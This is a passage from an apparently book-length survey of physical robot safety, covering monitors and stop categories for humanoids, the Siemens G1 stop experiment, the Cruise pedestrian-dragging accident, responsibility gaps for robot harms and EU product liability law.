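Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, show how quickly a filter's information can go out of date. They simulated obstacles that moved for a second and a half. With a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, the robot collided in about 71 percent of attempts on average, hardly better than the 76 percent without any filter. With a filter that updated the positions at every step, it collided in about 27 percent. That filter protected only the end of the arm, so the robot's elbow could still hit someone.

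Some filters learn what is safe from data instead of calculating it from distances. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that when two obstacles stood close together, such a filter might steer the arm away from one and into the other.

### False alarms

Other monitors try to predict when a learned controller is about to fail. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one, Sentinel, that detected over 97 percent of previously unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. A detection rate is hard to judge without knowing the false alarm rate and when the alarms come.

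*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested failure monitors for a robot arm in simulation. A simple monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress caught 88 percent of failures and raised a false alarm in 7.25 percent of successful attempts. If every alarm meant stopping and starting again, a false alarm rate above about 1 percent wasted more time than the monitor saved. A more elaborate monitor, set to a 5 percent false alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5 percent on new attempts.

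Many alarms also came too late. The researchers restarted 66 failed attempts from many points. In 32 of them, neither carrying on nor a scripted recovery movement offered good enough odds of success at any point. All the failures in these trials were tasks that ran out of time, and they led to lost hours rather than injuries. Someone who wants to prevent injuries would accept far more false alarms.

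But injuries are also much rarer than failed tasks, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one task in 10,000 includes a dangerous movement, and a monitor has the same 88 percent detection rate and 7.25 percent false-alarm rate. In a million tasks, it would catch 88 of the 100 dangerous movements and raise about 72,500 false alarms, more than 800 for each dangerous movement it caught. People learn to ignore such a monitor, as the Therac-25's operator had learned to press the key to proceed. Or they weaken it, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by a second.

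A monitor can also cause injury by wrongly classifying an action as safe. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor trained to decide whether a G1 could still halt upright or should go limp. In 179,650 simulated starts, the program for halting succeeded 96.4 percent of the time. The monitor wrongly approved 3.89 percent of the halts that would have failed, and 99.78 percent of its approvals were correct. If all these figures describe the same starts, the monitor must also have rejected about a third of the halts that would have worked, and the robot would have gone limp unnecessarily. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar monitor to start the halt before the robot reaches a state from which it can't stop safely.

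### Shared causes and harms that need understanding

A supervisor provides much less protection if the same cause can disable both it and the main controller. Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours, and the supervisor misses one in 10,000 of these movements. If the two fail independently, a dangerous movement gets through once every 10 million hours. Now suppose both use the same camera, and 1 percent of the dangerous movements happen because low sun blinds it. The supervisor would miss all of these, so a dangerous movement would get through about once every 100,000 hours, or 100 times as often.

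*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensors rather than duplicating computers. The safety program on Nesti and colleagues' rover used a different method from the neural network, but both relied on the same laser scanner, so neither could have avoided an obstacle that the scanner missed. The researchers kept the two programs in separate compartments of one computer chip and gave only the network's compartment internet access. This separation made the system harder to build, and a fault in the chip could still affect both programs.

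To save time, Park and colleagues' filter reads from inside π0.5 which object the arm is about to grasp, and treats everything else as an obstacle. If the model mistakes a person's hand for the cup it is supposed to pick up, the filter will let the arm close on the hand. Ding and colleagues were stricter about their G1. Its onboard laser scanner could stop it in front of obstacles, but they did not count this in their safety argument because nobody had established that the scanner was independent.

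Even an independent supervisor with perfect sensors can prevent only the harms its designers described in terms of distance, speed or force. For example, a kitchen robot could hand a knife to a five-year-old while moving slowly, pushing against nobody, and keeping the blade away from the child until the child takes the handle. A limit on speed or force would not prevent this. A minimum distance from people would, but it would also stop the robot from handing anyone a cup or helping an old person out of a chair.

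To stop a robot from handing a knife to a child while still allowing harmless handovers, the supervisor would have to recognise the knife, the child and the handover. That takes a large learned model, similar to the one that identifies obstacles in VLSA, and such a model is as hard to test or verify as the controller it supervises. Designers can still prevent some of these harms with cruder measures that don't depend on recognising objects or actions, such as keeping knives in a drawer the robot can't open.

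## Why stopping a robot is not always safe

When a supervisor detects danger, it usually stops the robot, as does a worker who presses the red emergency button. A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter when something goes wrong. In a factory, this nearly always means having the power off. A conveyor halts, a saw blade runs down, and brakes hold a bolted-down arm in place. The assumption that a machine without power is harmless works so well in factories that people easily forget they are making it.

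### The three stop categories

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts the power.
- A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on.

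Schneider Electric calls a category 0 stop "uncontrolled". According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. The advantage is that this stop needs very little to be working. The contactors open even if the main control program has frozen or is sending wrong commands. A category 1 stop needs working motors and software until the machine stands still, and a category 2 stop needs them for as long as the stop lasts.

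Cutting the power can leave even a fixed arm dangerous. If the arm has clamped a worker's hand against a table, its brakes keep the hand trapped until somebody releases them or drives the arm back. Brakes that released automatically would free the hand, but they would also let a raised arm sink onto somebody. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, and a drone with several rotors that loses power at a height of 20 metres hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 kilometres per hour.

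### The energy of a fall

A falling robot releases the energy it had because of its height, which is its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the height its centre of mass falls. For a 70 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, this is

70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules.

The robot arm in the earlier collision example, with an effective mass of 10 kg and a speed of 1 metre per second, had only 5 joules of kinetic energy, which was enough to exceed the ISO limit for the chest. A person under a falling humanoid would not absorb all 620 joules, because the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the energy and the robot's centre of mass would end up slightly above the floor. But even a tenth of the 620 joules would be 12 times the arm's energy.

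If the robot's joints stay stiff, it topples like a pole. The head of a uniform pole 1.8 metres tall hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8), or about 7.3 metres per second, faster than if it were dropped from that height. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. An adult watching the robot could step aside, but someone kneeling to clear a jam probably could not. The robot may then pin the person to the floor. Its weight is about 690 newtons, nearly five times the 140 newtons that ISO permits for a clamped chest, although the floor would probably bear part of it.

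Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reported in July 2026 that humanoid makers said they knew of no one their robots had seriously hurt or killed. This is weak reassurance, because few large humanoids have worked close to people so far. Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg).

### The Siemens experiment

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens described the most detailed attempt so far to fit a humanoid, the G1, with a conventional safety stop. The robot carried a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most sides of the 3-by-1.5-metre workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The light curtain, emergency button and safety computer were all standard industrial products that can meet the highest performance level.

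Ding and colleagues left out the contactors that usually cut a robot's power, because the G1 would have fallen without power. Instead, the safety computer sent a stop command by radio to a program on the robot's computer, which commanded the walking software to halt the robot and keep it balanced. Each radio message carried a sequence number and a checksum so the receiver could detect lost or damaged messages. If valid messages stopped arriving, the robot also had to halt. An operator had to reset it after any stop.

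They broke the reaction time into steps, partly from data sheets and settings and partly from measurements.

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 |
| Safety computer evaluates it | 15–40 |
| Radio carries the stop command | 30–39 |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 |

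The worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds, of which the certified equipment and the radio link take only a tenth of a second and the robot itself takes the rest. The robot's stopping time varies partly because, if it has one foot in the air, it must first put that foot down where it can balance. Stopping it more abruptly is not necessarily safer, because a sudden halt can knock it over.

Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link three times in each of four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting an antenna. The G1 came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but from 12 trials without a fall we can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the robot falls in fewer than about 22 percent of such stops. Ding and colleagues left a full study of stopping distances and reliability for later.

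Their main finding is that they could not certify that the G1 will obey a stop command without falling. The external equipment can establish only that the command was sent correctly. Engineers can calculate how often contactors fail, but the G1 uses its balancing software in their place, and nobody has established how often that software fails or how it behaves when it does. The software also runs on an ordinary computer that no one has approved for safety functions.

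Even the stop category is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to category 1, but the motors have to stay on to keep the robot standing, which fits the definition of category 2 better. They leave the question open until somebody verifies what the robot does internally and when its power goes off.

### Depending on the program that may have failed

An emergency stop is supposed to work when the main control program does not. But a balancing robot needs a similar program to stay standing after it stops, and often it is the same program that has malfunctioned. The robot can halt and stand if a person walks into the cell while the software is working properly, but if a worker presses the button because the balancing software has gone wrong, the button only sends another command to that software.

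A humanoid may also lose its balance some time after it has stopped. A de-energised arm stays safe without any computation, but a standing humanoid needs correct commands many times a second until someone switches it off properly. If a sensor fails ten minutes after a successful stop, the robot can still fall on the technician who came to inspect it.

Suppose a robot receives ten stop commands a day and falls in one of every 1,000 stops. It would fall about once every 100 days, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would fall about 100 times a day. These figures would be the same even if the Siemens safety computer worked perfectly.

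A designer could add a backup that cuts the power if the robot is still moving, say, 1.5 seconds after the command. This would help with a robot that is already thrashing on the floor, like the one at the Beijing conference, because it can't fall any further. If the robot is still upright, cutting the power stops the uncontrolled movement but causes a 620-joule fall. The small steps a robot takes to regain its balance could also trigger the backup, bringing down a robot that would have stayed up.

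### Kneeling, wheels and fences

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company encountered this problem with its humanoid, Digit. Engineers first gave the robot a remote emergency stop, then a safety controller outside its body. Digit fell when communication with that controller failed, so the safety equipment had created a new danger. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop that works even if communication fails. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard computer meets performance level d.

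A biped can use a category 1 stop safely only if it reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as kneeling or sitting, before the motors switch off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's latest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres under control would reduce the energy of any later fall from 620 to about 340 joules. But kneeling takes time and still requires working motors and software.

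David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that if the company's 80 kg humanoid loses its balance, for example because a knee joint stops responding, it first tries to recover. If it can't, it collapses onto itself. This should keep it from toppling onto someone a metre or two away, though it would protect a person within arm's reach less.

A robot on a wide base with at least three wheels mostly avoids this problem, because it stays upright without power. It can still tip over if it brakes too hard. If the front wheels are 0.3 metres ahead of the centre of mass, which is 0.9 metres high, the robot starts to tip at a deceleration of 9.81 × 0.3/0.9, or about 3.3 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, it therefore needs at least 0.6 metres to stop without tipping. If the robot is holding a heavy box that shifts the centre of mass forward by 0.1 metres,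 it needs at least 0.9 metres. Such a robot also can't climb stairs, and climbing stairs is one of the main reasons for giving a robot legs.

The most reliable remedy is to keep people away. Agility says all the humanoids it has deployed work behind physical barriers whenever their movement or stability presents a risk. A light curtain gives less protection from a humanoid than from a fixed arm, because a humanoid can topple through it. The distance to the curtain has to allow for the robot's height as well as its stopping time. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, a fence would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to work among people.

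### Predicting whether a stop will work

The Siemens study cites the monitor by Sun and colleagues, which triggers a stop while the robot can still halt safely. To train it, they recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it to another place and putting it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator and ran the stopping program from each one. If the simulated robot reached a standing posture without falling or hitting anything, they labelled that moment safe. They trained a neural network to predict this label from the robot's current state, adding examples from situations where its predictions had been wrong.

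In most of the unsafe moments in this task, the robot stayed upright with its feet still, but its upper body hit something while the stopping program moved its arms to their standard position. The program had no information about the robot's surroundings. A stop can therefore hurt someone even if the robot keeps its balance, for example if a person is leaning over the arm when it moves.

On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 percent of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30 percent of the safe ones. In simulation, the most cautious setting recognised 99.4 percent of unsafe states and raised false alarms in 38 percent of safe ones, while the least cautious recognised 81.5 percent and raised false alarms in 1.1 percent. On floors with more grip than usual, the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because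 the simulated robot's feet held fast when it braked and its body tipped over them.

Safety integrity level 2 requires more than a detection rate above 99 percent, although Sun and colleagues argue that such a rate is sufficient. Failing on fewer than one demand in 100 meets the level's numerical target for a rarely used function, but the standard also prescribes how developers must work. In addition, the monitor on the real robot reached only 94.1 percent. Three of the same researchers also wrote the Siemens study, which states more cautiously that the monitor provides no certifiable guarantee.

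Long and colleagues found that their stopping program succeeded in more than 94 percent of simulated starts below 2 metres per second, but became unreliable somewhere between 2 and 3. They also triggered stops near the riskiest moment of movements such as walking, dancing and fighting. Only 9 of 510 stops failed for the movements that their monitor rated as easiest, while all 30 failed for those it rated as hardest. An operator could use such ratings in advance to limit the robot's speed and forbid movements from which it can't stop, instead of relying on a last-moment prediction.

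### The Cruise accident

Stopping can also be dangerous for a driverless car. A car that halts in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, so many fallback programs make it pull over first. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the street while such a program was making it pull over.

Cruise commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published it as part of a longer report (Cruise, 2024). A human-driven Nissan first hit the woman as she crossed against a "Do Not Walk" signal and threw her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane.

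| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software begins to command braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
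| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The software had detected a collision, but it calculated the collision's location from the last tracked positions of objects. The woman lay too close to the car for its laser sensors to detect more than a raised leg. The software classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

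Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed, but it relied on an incorrect assessment of the collision. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, writes that the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff connected to it when it was already pulling over. The industry calls the goal of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. A car that stays where it is may be in the way, but it doesn't drag anyone. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian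 Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, a car should wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. This would have blocked traffic for some seconds or minutes.

Exponent thought that the car might have been unable to avoid the first impact even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman, citing Exponent's data, argues that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have prevented it. They agree that the car should not have moved again. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging.

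### A standard for robots that balance

IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. BSI, the British standards body, explains why existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots. The standard for driverless factory trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks they pose when they move around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces.

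ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to close this gap. It will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover their installation. The draft is at the committee stage, where members review the text and can still change it substantially.

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, according to ZDNet Korea. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028, which she called fast. Manufacturers have a large part in the work. Agility, for example, helped propose the standard and is helping to draft it. This gives the group practical experience of falling robots, but it also means that some members are helping to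 write requirements their own products will have to meet.

*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a different standard for legged robots that is already out. Chinese specialists developed its international test methods, which measure how well the robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. A good result would show a buyer that a robot rarely stumbles, but not what happens to people nearby when it does.

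Until 2028, a factory that buys a humanoid must rely mainly on barriers, certified equipment around the robot, and the manufacturer's own evidence about how it stops. That evidence has often been limited. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, as saying that humanoids lacked even a basic "big red button" to stop them.

The draft of the new standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It would therefore not apply to a humanoid in a home, or to one performing for a crowd like the G1 that kicked a boy in Xinjiang, even though the people near these robots have the least training.

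## Who answers for harm caused by a programming error

People generally blame someone for a harm if that person caused it by doing something wrong. Both conditions are hard to establish when the harm comes from a programming error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that tracing the events behind a computer-related disaster usually leads in many directions, so it can be unclear whose action caused the harm. Wrongdoing is also hard to find, because programmers rarely put errors into a robot on purpose, and whoever made the mistake may have left the company years before the robot injured anyone.

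### Nissenbaum on inevitable errors

In the essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would cause more and more harm that nobody would answer for. She described four barriers to accountability, and returned to them in 2022 as a co-author of *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues).

One reason responsibility can be hard to assign is that many people write a large program and each answers for only part of it. Suppose one company writes a module that gives joint speeds in degrees per second, another supplies a motor drive that expects radians per second, and an engineer at a third connects them. The arm then moves far too fast, although the module and the drive both match their own documentation. The engineer may still be to blame, since they should have checked the units. But an investigator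 could need months to establish this, and may then learn that the engineer had a week to connect 40 modules.

People also blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies use licence terms to keep ownership of a program while refusing liability for it.

Nissenbaum's remaining barrier to accountability is the belief that "bugs" are inevitable. If errors are a natural hazard of programming, the harm they cause seems like bad luck. She described how people accept this harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable".

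The belief that all software has errors is largely true of big programs, but it doesn't excuse any particular error. A manufacturer that sells an arm with an error as obvious as a reversed sign can't blame bad luck. A company that expects errors also has more reason to protect people from them, so it can't consistently claim that it had no reason to prepare for one. The Therac-25's manufacturer, for example, could have kept the hardware interlocks that made the same race condition harmless in the older machine.

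Cooper and colleagues point out that better tools can turn an "inevitable" error into a negligent one. Now that two researchers with AI agents can verify a small kernel in 102 days, a manufacturer has less excuse for an error in a 300-line safety program. Machine learning gives developers more excuse, because they can present wrong outputs as normal for a statistical method. A company whose robot completes 96 percent of its tasks might describe an injury as part of the expected 4 percent, even though the company decided where the robot would work and who would stand next to it.

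*Opening the sources of accountability*, an article in First Monday, describes Nissenbaum's two remedies. She wanted the software industry to adopt an explicit standard of care, so that skipping an agreed review or test would count as negligence. She also wanted courts to apply strict liability, under which a producer pays for the harm a defect causes even if nobody was careless.

The article accepts the standard of care but considers strict liability unjust for software. It distinguishes errors in programs whose intended behaviour was clear, which a careful review can usually catch, from failures in situations the designers did not foresee. A warning system that mistook the moon for a missile attack is an example of the second kind, and the article would not hold its engineers accountable in the same way. It instead recommends public source code, a self-imposed standard of care for developers,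 and sensible licences.

This is a good reason not to blame the engineers, but a weaker reason to refuse a victim compensation. If a delivery robot drives into a kneeling man because nobody thought of kneeling people, he is hurt just as badly as if a programmer had mistyped a number. Public code helps people find errors, and researchers have learned most of what they know about robot errors from open projects, but ArduPilot's code was public the whole time it contained the parachute error.

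### Matthias's responsibility gap

Robots that learn raise a harder problem, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control because the manual describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user expects a candle to explode.

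Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine changes its own program during use. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that experiments with its gait. It learns that galloping saves battery power, and while galloping around an apartment it runs into a small child. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer did not program it. Matthias concludes that nobody controls such actions well enough to be justly held responsible for them. He argues that society must either stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

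The argument focuses too narrowly on predicting specific movements. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait would sometimes speed up and that some apartments contain children, and it could have capped the robot's speed. In a footnote about a learning elevator, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a machine without properly advertising its dangers. His galloping robot also differs from most of today's learned walking controllers, whose makers train them before release and then leave the parameters fixed. Those makers can test the exact program they sell, though not in every situation.

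Another reply is that people can take on responsibility in advance. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap appears only if people choose arrangements that leave one, and that the complexity of the technology doesn't force them to. In the same year, Volvo announced that it would accept full liability for its cars whenever they were driving themselves. *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* addresses its advice to the many people who shape such machines, including policymakers, developers and users. Matthias's own account leaves room for this reply, because he thinks an operator who starts a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for what it does. However, a company's promise to pay for an injury doesn't make it guilty of causing one.

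Other philosophers have since divided the gap into four. Suppose a hospital robot with a learned controller knocks over a visitor:

- There is a culpability gap if nobody deserves blame.
- There is a gap in moral accountability if nobody can explain to the visitor what happened and why.
- There is a gap in public accountability if the hospital can't justify to citizens its decision to use the robot.
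- There is a gap in active responsibility if, before the accident, nobody saw it as their duty to prevent one.

A recording of the robot's sensor readings and commands would help explain the harm, and published safety evidence would help citizens judge the hospital's decision. The hospital could give a named person the authority to withdraw the robot. None of these measures would make anyone guilty if everyone had taken proper care, but the lack of a guilty person may not need fixing. As Matthias notes, society already accepts accidents that are no one's fault and shares their cost through taxes and insurance.

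Matthias later emphasized the role of power more than the difficulty of predicting what machines will do. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that to close the responsibility gap, society has to confront the big technology companies, as well as wealthy people who "can afford to ignore every rule".

### Dividing the blame in a fictional case

"The Case of the Killer Robot" is a set of invented newspaper stories that the computer scientist Richard Epstein wrote to teach ethics. In them, a factory robot kills its operator, Bart Matthews, and a prosecutor charges the programmer, Randy Samuels, with manslaughter. *Silicon Techtronics Promised To Deliver a Safe Robot*, by the fictional reporter Mabel Muckraker, describes evidence that implicates several other people.

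Samuels misread the formulas for the arm's motion, and his program made the arm swing violently. The robot detected the abnormal motion and alerted Matthews, as its designers had intended, but he had to enter a sequence of command codes to stop the arm. The police found his manual open at the index entries for "errors". Whoever designed the controls had made Matthews's life depend on looking something up while a heavy arm thrashed about, when a single large button would have been far better.

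His training had not prepared him either. The contract required 40 hours of training covering every dangerous condition, but the operators swore they had received about eight. One said nobody had told them the arm could swing violently, and employees considered the written test a joke. The company's managers had promised a robot that would cause "no bodily injury to the human operator", but that promise relied on training they did not deliver in full. In another story, a tester admits that she faked test results after her manager assured her that the robot was safe.

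Any one of these people could probably have prevented the death, so their shares of the blame don't have to add up to 100 percent, and finding another culprit doesn't reduce the programmer's share. But some can deserve more blame than others. The tester knew the results were false, and somebody at the company must have known the training was 32 hours short, whereas Samuels did not know about his error. For that reason he deserves less blame than they do, although the trouble began with his code.

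The evidence comes from a committee set up to defend Samuels, so readers should be cautious about accepting all of it. But the committee's main complaint is convincing. A prosecutor can point to the line of code Samuels wrote more easily than to the 32 hours of training that never took place.

### "Human error" at Volkswagen

In 2015 a robot at Volkswagen's factory in Baunatal, Germany, grabbed a man who was helping to install it and crushed him against a metal plate. *Robots can't kill you* (Chrisley, 2015) cites a company spokesperson who, based on initial conclusions, attributed the death to "human error" rather than a problem with the robot.

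Chrisley objects that a problem with the robot would have been human error too, since people write bad programs, choose faulty materials and plan poor installations. The term "human error" therefore doesn't identify who made the error, though most readers will probably think of the victim or a colleague beside him. It can also lead investigators to stop too early. Even if a worker did make a mistake, they should still ask why the arm could move with full force while someone was within its reach. In 2015, European machinery law already required that foreseeable human error during operation not lead to a hazardous situation.

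The contrast between "human error" and "a problem with the robot" wrongly suggests that no human would have been to blame if the robot had been faulty. Volkswagen's statement was only preliminary, however, and a worker can be at fault, for example by deliberately defeating an interlock. Chrisley also accepts that some industrial accidents are nobody's fault.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone like that worker a "moral crumple zone". According to AIhub, a person in this position absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of an impact. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching a television show, so she deserved some blame. But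 other people had decided that the car should wait a second before braking, without alerting her during that second.

### The Figure AI dispute

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, says he lost his job for warning that the company's humanoids were dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued on 21 November 2025 in a federal court in California.

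Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes his allegations in detail. Gruendel says that in his first week he found that Figure had no formal safety procedures, no incident-reporting system and no risk assessments for its robots. He also says that the chief executive and the chief engineer approved his first safety plan but told him that they disliked written product requirements. If that is true, it matters because it is hard to show that a robot has departed from requirements that were never written down.

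In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the robot could hit. According to the lawsuit, the force was 20 times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. The pain threshold depends on the part of the body, and using ISO's limits for a blow, 20 times the threshold would be 1,300 newtons for the face and 5,600 for the chest. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, who ignored him, and then told the chief engineer that employees had to be kept away from the robots. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. By his account, the company largely abandoned work on an emergency stop and removed another safety feature because somebody disliked how it looked.

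DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by a French law firm, reports that Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction". The company has since said it dismissed him for poor performance. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*, reports that it calls his allegations falsehoods and intends to discredit them in court. Gruendel says he had received a $10,000 pay rise the day after the impact test, which would weaken the company's explanation but not disprove it. By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling, settlement or trial date, and his claims remain allegations.

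A verdict might not settle how dangerous the robots are. As DDG explains, California law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. It also presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, unless the employer can show otherwise. Gruendel could therefore win even if the robots were safe, and he could lose if Figure had dismissed him for another reason, even if they were dangerous.

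Engineers have a duty to warn, but philosophers disagree about how far it goes. In 1981, Richard De George wrote about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a crash. He argued that engineers may go public if a product threatens serious harm and they have tried every internal channel, including the board. He thought they *must* go public only if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about change. Measurements of a robot's impact force are much better evidence than general unease. But De George's last condition excuses most engineers who expect their company to ignore them, and a company can encourage that expectation.

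An internal warning is still worth giving, because an executive who has read that a robot can cause severe permanent injury can no longer use ignorance of the danger as an excuse. If the robot later hurts someone, the warning may be the best evidence of who was at fault. This gives a careless company a reason to discourage written warnings, so laws that protect engineers from retaliation also protect this evidence.

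The problem extends beyond robots. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports a June 2026 lawsuit by Devin Kim, who worked on the chatbot Grok. Kim says a supervisor dismissed him just before he was to present to the company's leaders on safety.

### European law

A person with a serious injury needs money for treatment long before anyone has agreed who was to blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this by making companies liable without fault. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Robots already in use remain under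 the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. The robot's manufacturer is liable for an error in its control program, and so is a company that supplied the faulty program as a component. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies must settle how to divide the cost. This spares the victim much of the problem of many hands. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer, which matters because China makes most of the world's humanoids. Volunteers who write free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a robot is liable for defects in that code.

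A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the sale. That defence no longer applies if the software is still under the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from its updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. The parents of the child in Matthias's example would have to show that people are entitled to expect a toy not to run into children at speed. This should be easier than showing that someone could have predicted the gallop, which they would not have to do.

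Proof is often the hardest part of a case about software, because the company has the code and the records. Courts will be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses. They will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. If a humanoid falls over in a shop and its thrashing breaks a customer's wrist, the customer won't have to find the faulty line of code. In cases so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant will only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company will be able to try to rebut any of these presumptions.

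It also keeps an important defence, under which a company is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997 that this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular manufacturer knew. The defence should therefore rarely succeed for an ordinary programming error, since an expert who examined the right line could have recognised it. The relevant period now also lasts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a method two years after the sale that reveals the flaw, and the company is still sending updates, it can no longer rely on the flaw having been undiscoverable when the product was sold.

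The outcome is less clear for learned controllers, because an engineer can check any one state but not all of them. A court might find a dangerous response to one rare state discoverable if it asks whether an engineer could have checked that state, but not if it asks whether an engineer could have found it among all the others. If the defence succeeds, the victim gets nothing under the directive, which reopens something like Matthias's gap in law. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg had already done so under the old directive.

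The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, aims to prevent such injuries. It is due to replace the current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers will have to protect safety-related software against corruption, and an independent body will have to assess safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning. Lawyers may dispute whether this second requirement covers a controller that stopped learning before its sale. The regulation also requires records of changes to safety software and of the software's decisions, which would help an investigator explain an accident to the injured person.

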